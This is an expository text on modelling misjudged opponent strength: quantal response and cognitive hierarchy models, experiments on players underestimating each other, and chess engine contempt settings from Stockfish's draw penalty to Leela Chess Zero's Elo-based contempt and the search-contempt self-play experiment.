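Game theory usually starts from the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos point out in *Opponent-model search in games with incomplete information* (2023) that this assumes both players have unlimited computing power and each knows which equilibrium the other will choose. They call these assumptions opponent models in disguise. In other theories, players may choose imperfectly, predict each other wrongly, or both.

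A common model of imperfect choice is the logit rule. If a player expects an average payoff of U_j from option j, the probability of choosing it is

exp(λU_j) / Σ_k exp(λU_k)

where the sum runs over all the options. The number λ is the player's precision. At zero, every option is equally likely, and as λ grows, the player almost always chooses the best one.

Suppose an opponent has three replies to the trap. One refutes it, and the other two are mistakes that each give the setter 4 points. Either mistake leaves the opponent 6 points worse off than the refutation would, so the probability of an error is 2 / (e^(6λ) + 2).

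| Opponent's precision | Probability of a mistake | Average value of the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | +2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | +1.6 |
| 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| 0.48 | 0.10 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 0.005 | −2.0 |

In these terms, the players at the start of the section have a precision of 0.48, but each assumes the other's is 0.05. The logit rule makes a mistake less likely the more points it loses, whereas Reibman and Ballard's rule depends only on the rank of a reply. If the two wrong replies lost only 1 point instead of 6, an opponent with a precision of 0.48 would choose one or the other 55 per cent of the time. But the logit rule doesn't account for how hard the right reply is to find.

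In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, both players choose imperfectly and both know exactly how imperfectly. Each player's choice probabilities depend on the payoffs it expects, and those payoffs depend on the other player's actual probabilities. If both have a precision of 0.48, the setter correctly values the trap at −1.4 but still chooses it over the safe move 34 per cent of the time, because the setter also makes mistakes.

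Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, let players differ in precision and in their beliefs about others' precision. The general version is called subjective because these beliefs may be wrong, but they are the only thing players get wrong, since they know how someone of any given precision would act. If the setter has a precision of 0.48 but believes the opponent's is 0.05, the setter values the trap at +1.6 and chooses it 68 per cent of the time.

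An observer who sees a player set one bad trap cannot tell whether the player underestimated the opponent or chose badly. To distinguish the two, the observer needs to see many of the player's choices in games with different payoffs.

Several familiar assumptions are special cases of the subjective model. If all players have correct beliefs about each other's precision, the result is an equilibrium in which players of unequal strength know they are unequal. KataGo, a Go program, approximates this in training when it gives each side information about whether it is the stronger or the weaker player. In a version that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber studied in 2000, players differ in precision but each believes that everyone else is exactly like itself. A chess engine with the standard search makes the same assumption about its opponent.

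Rogers and colleagues also define a truncated version, in which each player knows the true proportions of the types below a certain precision and assumes that nobody is above it. This limit rises with the player's own precision, so better players have more accurate beliefs. Rogers and colleagues support this version with psychological evidence that people are overconfident, and with the argument that a player who could work out what a better player would do would probably want to do the same.

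### Level-k and cognitive hierarchies

Level-k models describe skill by how many steps a player reasons about others. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. The cognitive hierarchy model is similar, but a player at level k expects a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions.

In the trap example with three replies, a level-1 player expects a random reply, so it values the trap at +2 and sets it. But a level-1 opponent always finds the refutation, so when two level-1 players meet, both set traps that can't work. Two level-2 players also underestimate each other, since each expects a level-1 opponent and plays safe. This error does no harm, because a level-1 opponent would refute the trap as reliably as a level-2 one.

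In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player's choice depends on what share of the players below level 2 are random. If 40 per cent are random, the chance that the opponent makes a mistake is 0.4 × 2/3, or 27 per cent, and the level-2 player plays safe. If two-thirds are random, the chance is 44 per cent and the level-2 player sets the trap.

In both models, every player above level 0 believes that the opponent reasons less deeply. When two such players meet, at most one of them can be right, and if they are at the same level, they underestimate each other.

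Rogers and colleagues proved that the cognitive hierarchy is a limiting case of their truncated model. They place the levels at precisions of 0, γ, 2γ and so on, and let each player recognise only the lower levels. When γ is large, players above level 0 almost always choose the best reply to their beliefs. The remaining mistakes come from level-0 players, who choose at random, and from wrong beliefs about others.

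They compared the models in an experiment with 74 students at Caltech and UCLA, who played 17 games with simultaneous choices. In most games the models fitted about equally well, but some games separated them. In one, both players chose among A, B and C, with these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 |
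| B | 91 | 27 | 51 |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 |

If both players choose C, neither can gain by changing, so C is an equilibrium choice. Level-k reasoning never reaches C, because B has the highest average payoff against a random opponent, A is the best reply to B, and B is the best reply to A. In the experiment, 63 per cent chose C. The fitted quantal response equilibrium predicted 64 per cent, while the best-fitting cognitive hierarchy predicted 33 per cent, no better than random choice.

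The cognitive hierarchy did better than quantal response in a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. One option paid an unusually high prize if it succeeded, and 78 per cent of the players who had that option chose it. The hierarchy predicted 73 per cent and quantal response 51 per cent. Rogers and colleagues found significant evidence that players underestimate others, but only in some of the games. By contrast, *Cognitive Hierarchy* (2005) reports that the hierarchy fitted better than quantal response, and suggests that it is more natural to give up the assumption that players have correct beliefs about others than the assumption that they reply perfectly to the beliefs they hold.

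### What people assume about each other's precision

Weizsäcker (2003), in *Ignoring the rationality of others*, directly estimated players' beliefs about their opponents' precision by fitting two variants of quantal response equilibrium to three sets of experimental data on two-player games. Each variant had one parameter for a player's own precision and another for the precision the player attributed to the opponent, and both could vary from person to person. The subjects played as if they significantly underestimated their opponents' rationality, with the attributed precision lower on average than the actual precision.

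This finding is about choices, and people may not act on their beliefs. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), subjects played 14 games with three options per player and also stated what they expected their opponents to do. Their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices. On average, they failed to choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. In the 2003 model, a subject who expects a sensible opponent but forgets this when choosing will look like someone who underestimates the opponent.

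The type of game may also matter. *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games* (2009) used constant-sum games, which are equivalent to zero-sum games because the players divide a fixed total. Its subjects chose the equilibrium option more often and acted more consistently with their stated beliefs, though changes in procedure may have contributed to the difference.

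People can also learn to judge opponents accurately. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) reports a laboratory version of the trap choice. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing enough items after each of the first player's moves to bring the two moves' total to four. Beforehand, both players say whether they want to go first or second, and a random draw decides whose wish counts. Winning pays the first player 500 units and the second player 200, and losing pays 50.

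Asking to go first therefore relies on the opponent making a mistake. It is worthwhile if 500p + 50(1 − p) is more than 200, which again requires an error probability p above 1/3. If both players ask for the same role, each gets the first move half the time, so a mistake they share doesn't lower either player's average result.

Of 74 beginners, 78.4 per cent asked to go first in the first round. In the first two rounds, 36.5 per cent made a mistake as second player, so gambling on going first at best roughly broke even. By the twelfth round, only 2.7 per cent asked to go first. In the last two rounds, only 5.4 per cent made a mistake as second player, and the players were right to expect good play from each other.

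Rampal then mixed these players with 80 newcomers and told everyone whether their opponent was experienced. The experienced players asked to go first significantly more often against newcomers. In the first two rounds this was the right choice, because going first earned them 216 units on average and going second earned 194. In later rounds the newcomers had learned the game, and going second earned more. The experienced players asked to go first less and less often, but those who still did were underestimating their opponents.

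## Contempt settings in chess engines

A chess engine can allow for a weaker or stronger opponent without predicting that opponent's replies. The search works as usual, but a setting called contempt changes the values it compares. Programmers usually measure contempt in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Positive contempt makes the engine value positions as if the opponent were weaker, and negative contempt as if the opponent were stronger.

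### A lower score for draws

The oldest form of contempt changes only the value of a draw. When a line in the search ends in a repeated position, an engine normally scores it 0. In *Contempt factor*, Pettersson (2007) describes how his engine Mediocre could score it −50 instead. Suppose the engine can either repeat the position or play on with a score of −30. Without contempt it repeats, because 0 is better than −30. With a contempt of 50, the repetition scores −50, so the engine plays on. If playing on scored −60, it would still take the draw. Pettersson used 50 in the opening, 25 in the middlegame and 0 in the ending.

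Costalba (2012) added the same device to the engine Stockfish, calling it "very crude and very basic" in the log entry for the change, *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*. The next day Costalba corrected it so that the engine always calculated the draw score from its own side's point of view (Costalba, 2012, *Dev Builds » 20121006-0812*).

The draw penalty has no effect unless the search reaches a draw. An engine can exchange most of the pieces and reach an endgame with few winning chances long before any position repeats. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, added an adjustable draw score in 2020. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* reports that the setting had little effect on the engine's choice of openings.

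### A bonus for keeping the pieces on

Stockfish's developers replaced the draw penalty in December 2017. Nicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, explains that rival engines at TCEC had shown the value of good contempt by staying in a complicated middlegame when slightly worse, instead of simplifying into a drawn endgame. A developer of Komodo, one of these rivals, is quoted by hgm in *Wilo rating properties from FGRL rating lists* as saying that the model for this behaviour was a grandmaster who avoids exchanges against a weaker player and waits for a mistake.

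The new form adds a bonus for the engine's own side to every position it evaluates. A programmer posting as syzygy explained the calculation in the forum thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt* (2021). At the time, Stockfish's evaluation averaged a middlegame score and an endgame score, weighted by how many pieces remained. Contempt added twice as much to the middlegame score as to the endgame score. A level position with many pieces therefore scored well above 0 for Stockfish, while a repetition still scored 0.

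Suppose contempt adds 40 centipawns when all the pieces are on the board and 20 in a pure endgame. The engine can keep the pieces in a position worth −15 or exchange into an endgame worth 0. Without contempt, it exchanges. With contempt, the two positions score +25 and +20, so it keeps the pieces. It will give up at most 20 centipawns to avoid the endgame and at most 40 to avoid a repetition, so contempt of this size can't justify giving up a piece for nothing.

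The bonus also affects the opponent's turns in the search. On those turns the search looks for the reply that is worst for the engine, and exchanges reduce the engine's bonus, so the simulated opponent tries to simplify. *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549* (syzygy1, 2018) describes how, when a user analyses a position with contempt for White, White plays actively and Black passively. In terms of the earlier example with quiet and sharp replies, the simulated opponent knows it is weaker, but it still finds every tactical refutation that the search can find.

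### Tests against weaker and equal opponents

Contempt improved Stockfish's results against a weaker engine. Nicolet reports two matches of 20,000 games each between the then-current version and Stockfish 7, which was about two years old. The newer version led by 121 Elo without contempt (a score of 66.8 per cent) and by 154 Elo with a contempt of 40 (70.8 per cent). The gain is far too large to be chance, and further tests showed that it grew steadily as contempt rose from 0 to 40.

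The developers also wanted a default value that would not weaken the engine against an equal opponent. Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, reports that in tests against the current version without contempt, values of 10, 15 and 20 passed and 25 failed, so 20 became the default. Each test ran until the results clearly favoured one of two hypotheses, a small loss of strength or an even smaller gain. A setting that weakens the engine by a fraction of an Elo point would usually pass, so a pass does not prove that contempt does no harm.

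A longer match gives a better estimate of how much contempt might weaken an engine. With a very long time limit, contempt 20 scored 1,096 wins, 1,040 losses and 6,385 draws against contempt 0. That is a lead of 2.3 Elo with a margin of error of 3.7, so contempt 20 is unlikely to weaken the engine by more than about 1.5 Elo.

In these tests, one engine wrongly treats the other as weaker, while its opponent correctly assumes an equal. The tests show that a mild underestimate barely hurts an engine's results against an opponent that judges correctly, but they don't show what happens when both sides underestimate each other. In the forum thread *Stockfish 9 is OUT!*, a user named corres objected that tests against a near-copy may also fail to reveal losses against other strong engines. He estimated that contempt 20 loses about 5 Elo against an equal rival, but gave no games to support the figure.

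When a contempt setting helps an engine against weak opponents and hurts it against strong ones, no single Elo rating can describe the engine, as a forum user called Michel points out in the discussion *Contempt and the ELO model*. Kryukov, who joined that discussion, therefore includes a second figure in his own rating list, which measures how an engine's performance changes with the rating gap.

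### Draws when both sides use contempt

Stockfish's developers came closest to measuring mutual underestimation when they played contempt 20 against contempt 7, because they worried that the higher setting might do worse. Both sides treated the other as weaker, but by different amounts. Neither gained a measurable advantage, and fewer games ended in draws than in other short-game tests in which neither side used contempt.

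| Short-game test | Contempt of the two sides | Games | Draws | Decisive-to-drawn ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 0 and 0 | 83,360 | 64% | 0.57 |
| January 2018 | 20 and 7 | 20,000 | 58% | 0.73 |
| October 2019 | 0 and 0 | 21,912 | 65% | 0.54 |

The last row comes from Geschwentner (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20191031-1605*. The difference is in the direction that mutual underestimation should produce, and with so many games it is not due to chance. But the engine changed between tests, and the testing conditions may also have changed. The similar results in 2017 and 2019 make those changes a less likely explanation but don't rule them out. A proper comparison would keep the engine version, openings and time limit the same and change only the contempt on both sides.

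Another test shows more directly that contempt increases both wins and losses. In *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*, Vizvezdenec (2018) raised Stockfish's default contempt from 21 to 24 after playing 40,000 games with each value against Stockfish 9.

| Contempt | Wins | Draws | Losses | Lead over Stockfish 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9,487 | 26,932 | 3,581 | 51.7 Elo |
| 24 | 9,759 | 26,448 | 3,793 | 52.2 Elo |

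The higher setting produced 272 more wins and 212 more losses, which nearly cancelled in the score. Stockfish 9's default contempt was 20, so if the testers didn't change it, both sides were using contempt here too.

A private test from 2020 provides much weaker evidence. SCCT, a hobbyist site that runs engine matches, paired Stockfish with Cfish, a close relative that used the same neural network. They drew 456 of 500 games at default settings, 423 when both had a contempt of 40 and 426 when only Cfish did. But the matches with contempt used only openings that had led to decisive games in an earlier test, which could by itself explain the fall in draws. The default contempt was also probably 24 rather than 0. Adding contempt to the second engine made almost no further difference, which would be odd if contempt had caused the fall.

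### Why Stockfish dropped the setting

In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network, known as NNUE, to evaluate positions. The engine's contempt setting belonged to the older, hand-written evaluation, and the developers removed the setting in June 2021. Nicolet (2021) writes in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* that they had tried hard to make contempt work with the network but that "nothing really worked". He advises users who still want it to download a version from July 2020.

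At first, syzygy thought contempt and the neural network were incompatible in principle, because the network gives one score and has no separate middlegame and endgame scores to raise by different amounts. He withdrew the argument because a programmer can add a bonus to the network's score and reduce that bonus as pieces leave the board. Other users pointed out that Komodo Dragon, which also uses such a network, still had working contempt. The failure therefore seems particular to Stockfish, where a test that syzygy cited had not shown a clear enough effect.

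He also suggested telling the network which side was the stronger engine, as KataGo's training does, but expected this to be "terribly messy" because it would need games between engines of different strengths.

Users had also complained about the scores that contempt produced. In the same thread as syzygy, Madeleine Birchfield objected that contempt inflated Stockfish's evaluations by 24 centipawns on websites where people could not change the setting. People analysing a game usually want to know who is better, and have no weaker opponent to beat. According to ChessBase's *Komodo Help*, a contempt of 10 in Komodo also raises the displayed score by about 10 centipawns, more in the opening and less in the endgame.

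### Trend and optimism

Stockfish's contempt had a second part, which the engine adjusted itself. Stockfish searches repeatedly, each time a little deeper, and before each new search it changed the bonus according to how well it was doing. Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180304-1555*, gave this adjustment an S-shaped curve, so that it responded most strongly in balanced positions. The developers kept this part when they removed the option, and renamed it "trend".

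In November 2021, Stockfish added a similar term called optimism (Nicolet, 2021, *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*). Stockfish already multiplied the network's score by a factor that fell from 1.8 early in the middlegame to 0.9 in a pure endgame. With more pieces on the board, a good position therefore scores higher and a bad one scores lower, so the engine keeps pieces when it is ahead and exchanges them when it is behind. Optimism adds a small amount before the multiplication, which changes the score at which the engine switches between keeping and exchanging pieces.

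Suppose the network scores a position at −10 whether or not the players exchange pieces. The engine scales this to −18 with the pieces on and −9 with them off, so it exchanges. If optimism adds 20 before scaling, the scores become +18 and +9, and the engine keeps the pieces even though its position is slightly worse.

According to Nicolet, optimism had to make Stockfish stronger against an equal opponent, whereas contempt only had to avoid making it weaker. Optimism also differs from contempt in leaving the displayed scores unchanged on average, he writes. Optimism produced no measurable gain in 165,048 short games, but it passed testing in longer games with 30,762 wins and 30,287 losses, a gain of about 1.4 Elo. xoto10 (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20220515-1820*, then tuned optimism for more aggressive play and gained about 1.8 Elo in the longer games.

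A slightly riskier style therefore improved Stockfish's results even against an opponent of equal strength. Its developers chose the size of the contempt term based on results against such opponents, so the improvement may come from correcting a tendency to simplify too early rather than from underestimating the opponent.

The scores did become lopsided. *Regression analysis of the eval-result relationship* found in 2022 that a score of +200 corresponded to an average result of 0.80, and −200 to 0.13 instead of the 0.20 that symmetry would require. A change that September, reprinted in *Rating CEDR=3555* (2022), removed the parameters responsible. VandeVondele (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20231115-1835*, simplified optimism again and made the term symmetric. Later versions kept optimism but did not restore the contempt option, which is still absent from Stockfish 18 (2026).

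### Contempt from an Elo difference

Leela Chess Zero took another approach in version 0.30, released in 2023. Its network predicts separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Unlike a single score, these distinguish a level position in which neither side has winning chances from one in which both do. Leela's contempt uses this difference.

The method treats a game's result as a random number with mean μ and spread s. If the number is above 1 the player wins, if it is below −1 the player loses, and anything between is a draw. Let W and L be the probabilities of a win and a loss, and let

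A = ln(1/W − 1) and B = ln(1/L − 1)

Then

s = 2 / (A + B) and μ = (B − A) / (A + B)

A large spread s means a sharp position, in which either side may win. Ajedrecista gives the formula for s² in the thread *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*. In the same thread, Oliver Roese derives the underlying relation from the model behind Bayeselo, Rémi Coulom's rating program.

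Leela then shifts the mean in proportion to the squared spread:

μ′ = μ + k × s²

Here k grows with the Elo difference that the user enters. The squared spread measures how much a position favours the stronger player, and *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* borrows it as a general score for sharpness. Finally, Leela turns the shifted mean back into probabilities:

W′ = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − μ′) / s)) and L′ = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + μ′) / s))

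In an invented position, the network gives a 20 per cent chance of a win, 50 per cent of a draw and 30 per cent of a loss. A is 1.39 and B is 0.85, so s is 0.90 and μ is −0.24. If k is 1, the mean rises by 0.80 to 0.56. The chance of a win becomes 38 per cent and that of a loss 15 per cent, so the value the search uses, W − L, rises from −0.10 to +0.23.

The value of a quiet, level position changes much less. With 5 per cent wins, 90 per cent draws and 5 per cent losses, the position has a spread of only 0.34, and its value rises from 0 to +0.03. Contempt therefore makes Leela switch from the quiet position to the sharp one. Leela can also widen or narrow the spread to match the players' rating, since weaker players draw less often.

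### What the settings change

Leela's contempt changes the network's value for each position, and therefore Q in the PUCT rule, but not its policy P, the prior probabilities it gives to moves. The search still starts with the moves Leela would normally consider, and it may need many visits before the new values outweigh the priors. The developers recommend at least 10,000 visits per move. They also warn that Leela will still find combinations beyond the players' supposed strength. Like Stockfish's old setting, Leela's contempt is a general adjustment for weakness and does not predict where a particular opponent will go wrong.

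Two other settings modify contempt and its display. Attenuation multiplies the Elo difference, so a difference of 400 with an attenuation of 0.5 has the effect of 200. The developers suggest 0.5 for preparing openings, as a compromise between realistic and objective play. Objectivity affects only the displayed score. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, a value of 0 shows the shifted evaluation that the search uses, and a value of 1 is meant to show an objective one.

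The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler tried the method with White rated 2700 and Black 400 points lower. In a well-known line of the Semi-Slav Defence, Leela recommended pushing the g-pawn two squares on move five, where Black can take it. Sadler warns that other strong engines given such a position will head for a worse but defensible endgame. The user must let Leela continue with the same contempt to see how the idea is supposed to work. The developers told him that 400 points was already close to the limit.

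### When the rating gap is too large

A large enough shift makes even bad positions look good. Suppose the rating gap is seven times as large as before, so k is 7. The table adds a third position, in which the player has thrown away material and is probably losing.

| Position | Win / loss, no contempt | Value | Value with k = 1 | Win / loss with k = 7 | Value with k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
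| Sharp, slightly worse | 20% / 30% | −0.10 | +0.23 | 99% / 0% | +0.99 |
| Quiet, level | 5% / 5% | 0.00 | +0.03 | 36% / 0% | +0.36 |
| Material down | 2% / 70% | −0.68 | −0.51 | 67% / 2% | +0.65 |

With the larger shift, the losing position scores higher than the level one because its spread is wider. Almost all very sharp positions score close to a certain win, so the search barely penalises losing a pawn or even a piece.

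In a TCEC game in January 2023, a test version of Leela lost with Black to a much weaker engine called Cheese. Plutie (2023), in *Cheese*, explains that Leela was using a rating gap of 660 points, which attenuation reduced to 60 per cent of that value. Leela estimated its chance of winning at 80 per cent at the end of the preset opening, and its estimate was the same after several unsound piece sacrifices. It correctly assumed that Cheese was weaker, but overestimated how much it could safely give away.

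In the same thread H. G. Muller, who also writes chess engines, argued that the method was wrong. He said that an engine should always prefer a larger advantage to a smaller one against the same opponent, and that contempt should discourage it from simplifying but never encourage it to give up material. Leela's formula meets the first requirement when two positions have the same spread, because it shifts both equally. Their order can change only when the spreads differ, which can happen after a sacrifice because sacrifices often make a position sharper.

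The developers responded by capping the Elo difference at 420. Version 0.31 brought Leela's internal ratings closer to those of human players and let users adjust the limit on sharpness, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*. Low ratings had also caused trouble. When one of Sadler's readers set White's rating to 1800 or 2200, Leela walked its king from e1 to d2, c3 and then c2 between moves five and eight.

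Leela Chess Zero's team turned contempt off against an opponent near the engine's own strength. The team's published tournament settings show a contempt of 0 for three successive TCEC finals against Stockfish, in seasons 24 to 26. In season 21, the team used the older draw-score settings in the division before the final, then removed them for the final.

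## Search-contempt: self-play in which both sides treat the other as weak

Leela's contempt setting makes sharp positions look better against a weaker opponent, but it can't predict which reply that opponent will choose. In early 2025, Joshi modified Leela using a method called search-contempt. It leaves the network's values alone and changes how the search chooses the opponent's replies, so that they stay as poor as those of a much shorter search.

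When an engine with this setting plays a copy of itself, each side underestimates the other by the same known amount. Joshi's experiment changed only the assumption about the opponent and kept the engine, the network and the number of visits the same, unlike the Stockfish tests with contempt on both sides.

### Freezing the opponent's replies

Search-contempt adds one parameter to ordinary tree search, N_scl, which stands for search-contempt node limit. On each pass down the tree, the search chooses moves as follows:

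- At the player's own turns, it uses PUCT.
- At the opponent's turns, it uses PUCT until the position has had N_scl visits.
- It then stores how many visits each reply has received. On later passes it draws a reply at random in proportion to the stored counts, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

The search follows reply a in position s with probability N_scl(s, a) / N_scl, where N_scl(s, a) is the stored count for that reply. Each of the opponent's positions has its own counts, so a position near the root may freeze while newer ones below it still use PUCT. The player's own turns never freeze, even after a frozen reply. As the search continues, the simulated player gets better at punishing the mistakes that the simulated opponent keeps making.

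In an invented example, N_scl is 5 and the player can choose a safe move worth 0 or a move T. The opponent has three replies to T. Reply x initially looks best for the opponent, so it gets three of the first five visits and the other two replies get one each. Deeper search then finds that x loses and that another reply, y, refutes T. The table shows 500 visits through T. For simplicity, each reply has a fixed value, and the counts for the ordinary search are only meant to be typical.

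| Reply | First five visits | Value to the player | Visits in ordinary search | Visits in search-contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | +0.8 | 25 | 300 |
| y | 1 | −0.5 | 460 | 100 |
| z | 1 | +0.2 | 15 | 100 |
| **Average value of T** | | | **−0.41** | **+0.42** |

The ordinary search moves its visits to y and rejects T. Search-contempt finds the same values but still sends 60 per cent of its visits to x, so it ranks T above the safe move. A real opponent with 1,000 visits will find y, and the player will get −0.5.

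Joshi, who published the code under the username amjshl, explains in *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero* that the simplest way to read N_scl is as an upper limit on the number of positions the opponent searches. This is nearly exact, but an opponent who searched five positions and played the most visited reply would always choose x, whereas the frozen opponent still plays y one time in five. The frozen opponent behaves like a player who searches five positions and then samples a move at a temperature of 1. A later version of the code (amjshl, 2025) has a separate temperature for the frozen counts, which makes the simulated opponent more or less random without changing how far it searches.

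This opponent is weak but doesn't account for its weakness when choosing moves. Its first five visits use the ordinary search for both sides, so it chooses its reply as if both players would continue to play well. Unlike the simulated opponent under Stockfish's old contempt, it doesn't steer towards positions that are easy to handle.

At the lowest setting, an N_scl of 1, the stored counts contain a single visit, which goes to the reply with the highest prior, so the opponent always plays the network's first choice without any search. An infinite N_scl never freezes the counts, which restores the ordinary search. The code's default of one billion has the same effect.

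Joshi calls the random draw Thompson sampling, but the term usually refers to a method for choosing repeatedly between uncertain options. The player keeps a probability distribution for each option's payoff. For each choice, it draws one value from each distribution, takes the option with the highest draw and updates that option's distribution with the result. Its choices therefore move towards the better options as evidence accumulates. In search-contempt, the probabilities stay fixed because the method is meant to ignore new evidence about the opponent's replies.

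Search-contempt closely resembles a special case of opponent-model search in which both sides share an evaluation function and the opponent looks fewer moves ahead. That search was slow because it lost much of alpha-beta's pruning. PUCT doesn't use alpha-beta pruning, so search-contempt doesn't lose speed this way, and amjshl reports that Leela searches more positions per second when N_scl is low.

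A different drawback of search-contempt is that the two sides can't share one search tree, as they can in ordinary self-play. There, if White plays a move that received 600 of its 1,000 visits, Black can begin its own search with those 600 already in place. With search-contempt, White's tree contains frozen replies for Black, but Black must now choose between those moves at full strength. Joshi's program therefore clears the tree after every move.

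Search-contempt needs 1,000 new visits in this example, while an ordinary engine that reuses its tree would need only 400. Joshi nevertheless describes the computation for the two methods as similar, since both use 1,000 visits a move. The difference in new visits would shrink if each side in search-contempt kept its own tree and returned to it after the other's move.

### From 95 draws to 42

Joshi ran the self-play experiment with an existing strong Leela network, 1,000 visits per move and a low sampling temperature. Both sides had the same N_scl, and they played 100 games at each setting.

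| N_scl | Decisive-to-drawn ratio | Draws in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (ordinary search) | 0.05 | about 95 |
| 8 | about 1 | about 50 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 42 |
| 1 | above 2.5 | fewer than 29 |

The paper is inconsistent about the third row. Its text first says that the ratio reaches 1 at an N_scl of 8, then that it is about 1 at 5, but the caption of a table of match results gives 1.38 at 5. These figures are compatible if the ratio passes 1 near 8 and Joshi loosely rounded the value at 5. With only 100 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a measured ratio of 1.38 runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the data can't distinguish 1.38 from 1.

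The main effect is far too large to be due to chance. If chess is a draw with best play, at least 58 of the 100 games at an N_scl of 5 contained a mistake that turned a drawn position into a lost one, compared with about five in ordinary self-play.

Joshi attributes this to each side giving weight to moves that work against a weak opponent but may be objectively bad. Each side is wrong to assume a weak opponent, because the real one searches 1,000 positions instead of five and also sets traps, which the simulated one never does.

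Perhaps more surprisingly, the share of decisive games started to rise only when N_scl fell below 50. A player with 1,000 visits who assumes its opponent has 50 underestimates it by a factor of 20, yet the number of draws hardly changed. Samples of this size are too small to distinguish a small rise, say from five decisive games to nine, from chance. Still, the pattern agrees with Cutler and Staelin's simulations, in which a misjudgement made no difference until it was large enough to change a move.

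Part of the reason is that a position freezes only after it has had N_scl visits, and the visits at any one level of the tree add up to at most 1,000. When N_scl is 50, at most 19 positions at each of the opponent's levels can exceed it, compared with 166 when N_scl is 5. A strong network will also usually have found the right reply within 50 visits, so the frozen counts already favour it.

Traps may not be the only reason the games became more decisive. If the best reply has 60 per cent of the frozen visits at each of the opponent's turns, only 22 per cent of the visits are still on the line of best replies after three such turns. The player therefore sees less of what will really happen. An ordinary search with fewer visits would have the same handicap without underestimating the opponent. This second cause could be ruled out if ordinary self-play at 200 visits a move still produced about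 95 draws, but Joshi did not run that test.

The games support the explanation by traps. Joshi writes that with ordinary search most games are alike, and both sides quickly exchange pieces and reach a drawn endgame. At an N_scl of 5, almost every game has complications such as trapped pieces, long-term sacrifices, perpetual checks and checkmates in the middle of the board. There is no particular reason to expect a search that was merely shallower to favour these.

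Joshi estimates that interesting positions are 20 to 30 times as common at low settings. This number is only an impression, because it comes from a quick scan of the games with no definition of "interesting".

### A pawn move that loses

In one self-play game with an N_scl of 5, search-contempt picks a bad move. White is to move, and ordinary search values the position at 0.0 on a scale from −1 (Black wins) to +1 (White wins). Ordinary search would put a rook on d1, but search-contempt pushes a pawn to d6.

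After d6, the network without search values the position at 0.004, which is practically level. Joshi gives the position's objective value as −0.82, which means White can expect to score about 9 per cent. The network's value does not start to fall until one move later, when it drops to −0.34.

An opponent limited to five visits misses the danger to White and even evaluates the position as slightly favourable to White. White's search has 1,000 visits and can examine Black's strong reply, but only in proportion to that reply's share of the first five visits, however badly the line turns out for White. The real Black then searches the same position with 1,000 visits of its own.

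Generally, the setting favours moves after which a search of N_scl visits and a search of 1,000 visits give different results, and the preference grows with the difference. Joshi suggests using this to produce chess puzzles. A position that the engine evaluates wrongly at five visits but correctly at 1,000 probably contains a tactic that is hard to see, and raising both visit counts should yield harder puzzles.

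The d6 example also shows how search-contempt makes the player less likely to mistake the opponent's good move for a blunder, a danger Donkers found in opponent-model search. The simulated opponent is the same network with less search, so when it misjudges a move, the player has usually examined that move more closely.

But the danger remains when the player's own deeper search is wrong. If the search overrates the player's chances after reply x, the frozen opponent keeps playing x, and the error directly inflates the value of the player's move.

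### Traps or random moves

The experiment was meant to produce varied training games, which AlphaZero gets by sampling moves at a high temperature. Search-contempt and high temperature both weaken play, so Joshi asked which weakens it less for the same share of decisive games.

The comparison used two temperature schedules for ordinary search. Joshi doesn't give their values but says that one is higher than the other at every move. In self-play with 1,000 visits, the low schedule produced a ratio of 0.05 and the high one 1.38. Search-contempt with an N_scl of 5 and the low schedule also produced a ratio of 1.38, so Joshi played it against ordinary search with the high schedule for 100 games.

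| Player | N_scl | Temperature | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-contempt | 5 | Low | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| Ordinary search | None | High | 17 | 46 | 37 |

Search-contempt's lead of 70 Elo has a wide margin of error, which follows from the spread of the individual results. A win lies 0.4 above the average score of 0.6, a draw 0.1 below it and a loss 0.6 below it, so the variance per game is

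0.37 × 0.4² + 0.46 × 0.1² + 0.17 × 0.6² = 0.125

The standard error over 100 games is √(0.125 / 100), or 0.035. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the score is therefore 53 to 67 per cent, or 21 to 122 Elo. Search-contempt was very probably the stronger player here, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The lead is over randomised play, not over the engine's best play. At equal shares of decisive games, an engine that sets unsound traps beats one that picks some of its moves at random. That is plausible, since the opponent must at least answer a trap, while a random inferior move may achieve nothing.

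The match does not measure how much strength an engine loses by underestimating its opponent. Measuring that would require a match between search-contempt and ordinary search at the same low temperature. The rise in decisive games suggests that search-contempt would lose, but Joshi reports no result for such a match.

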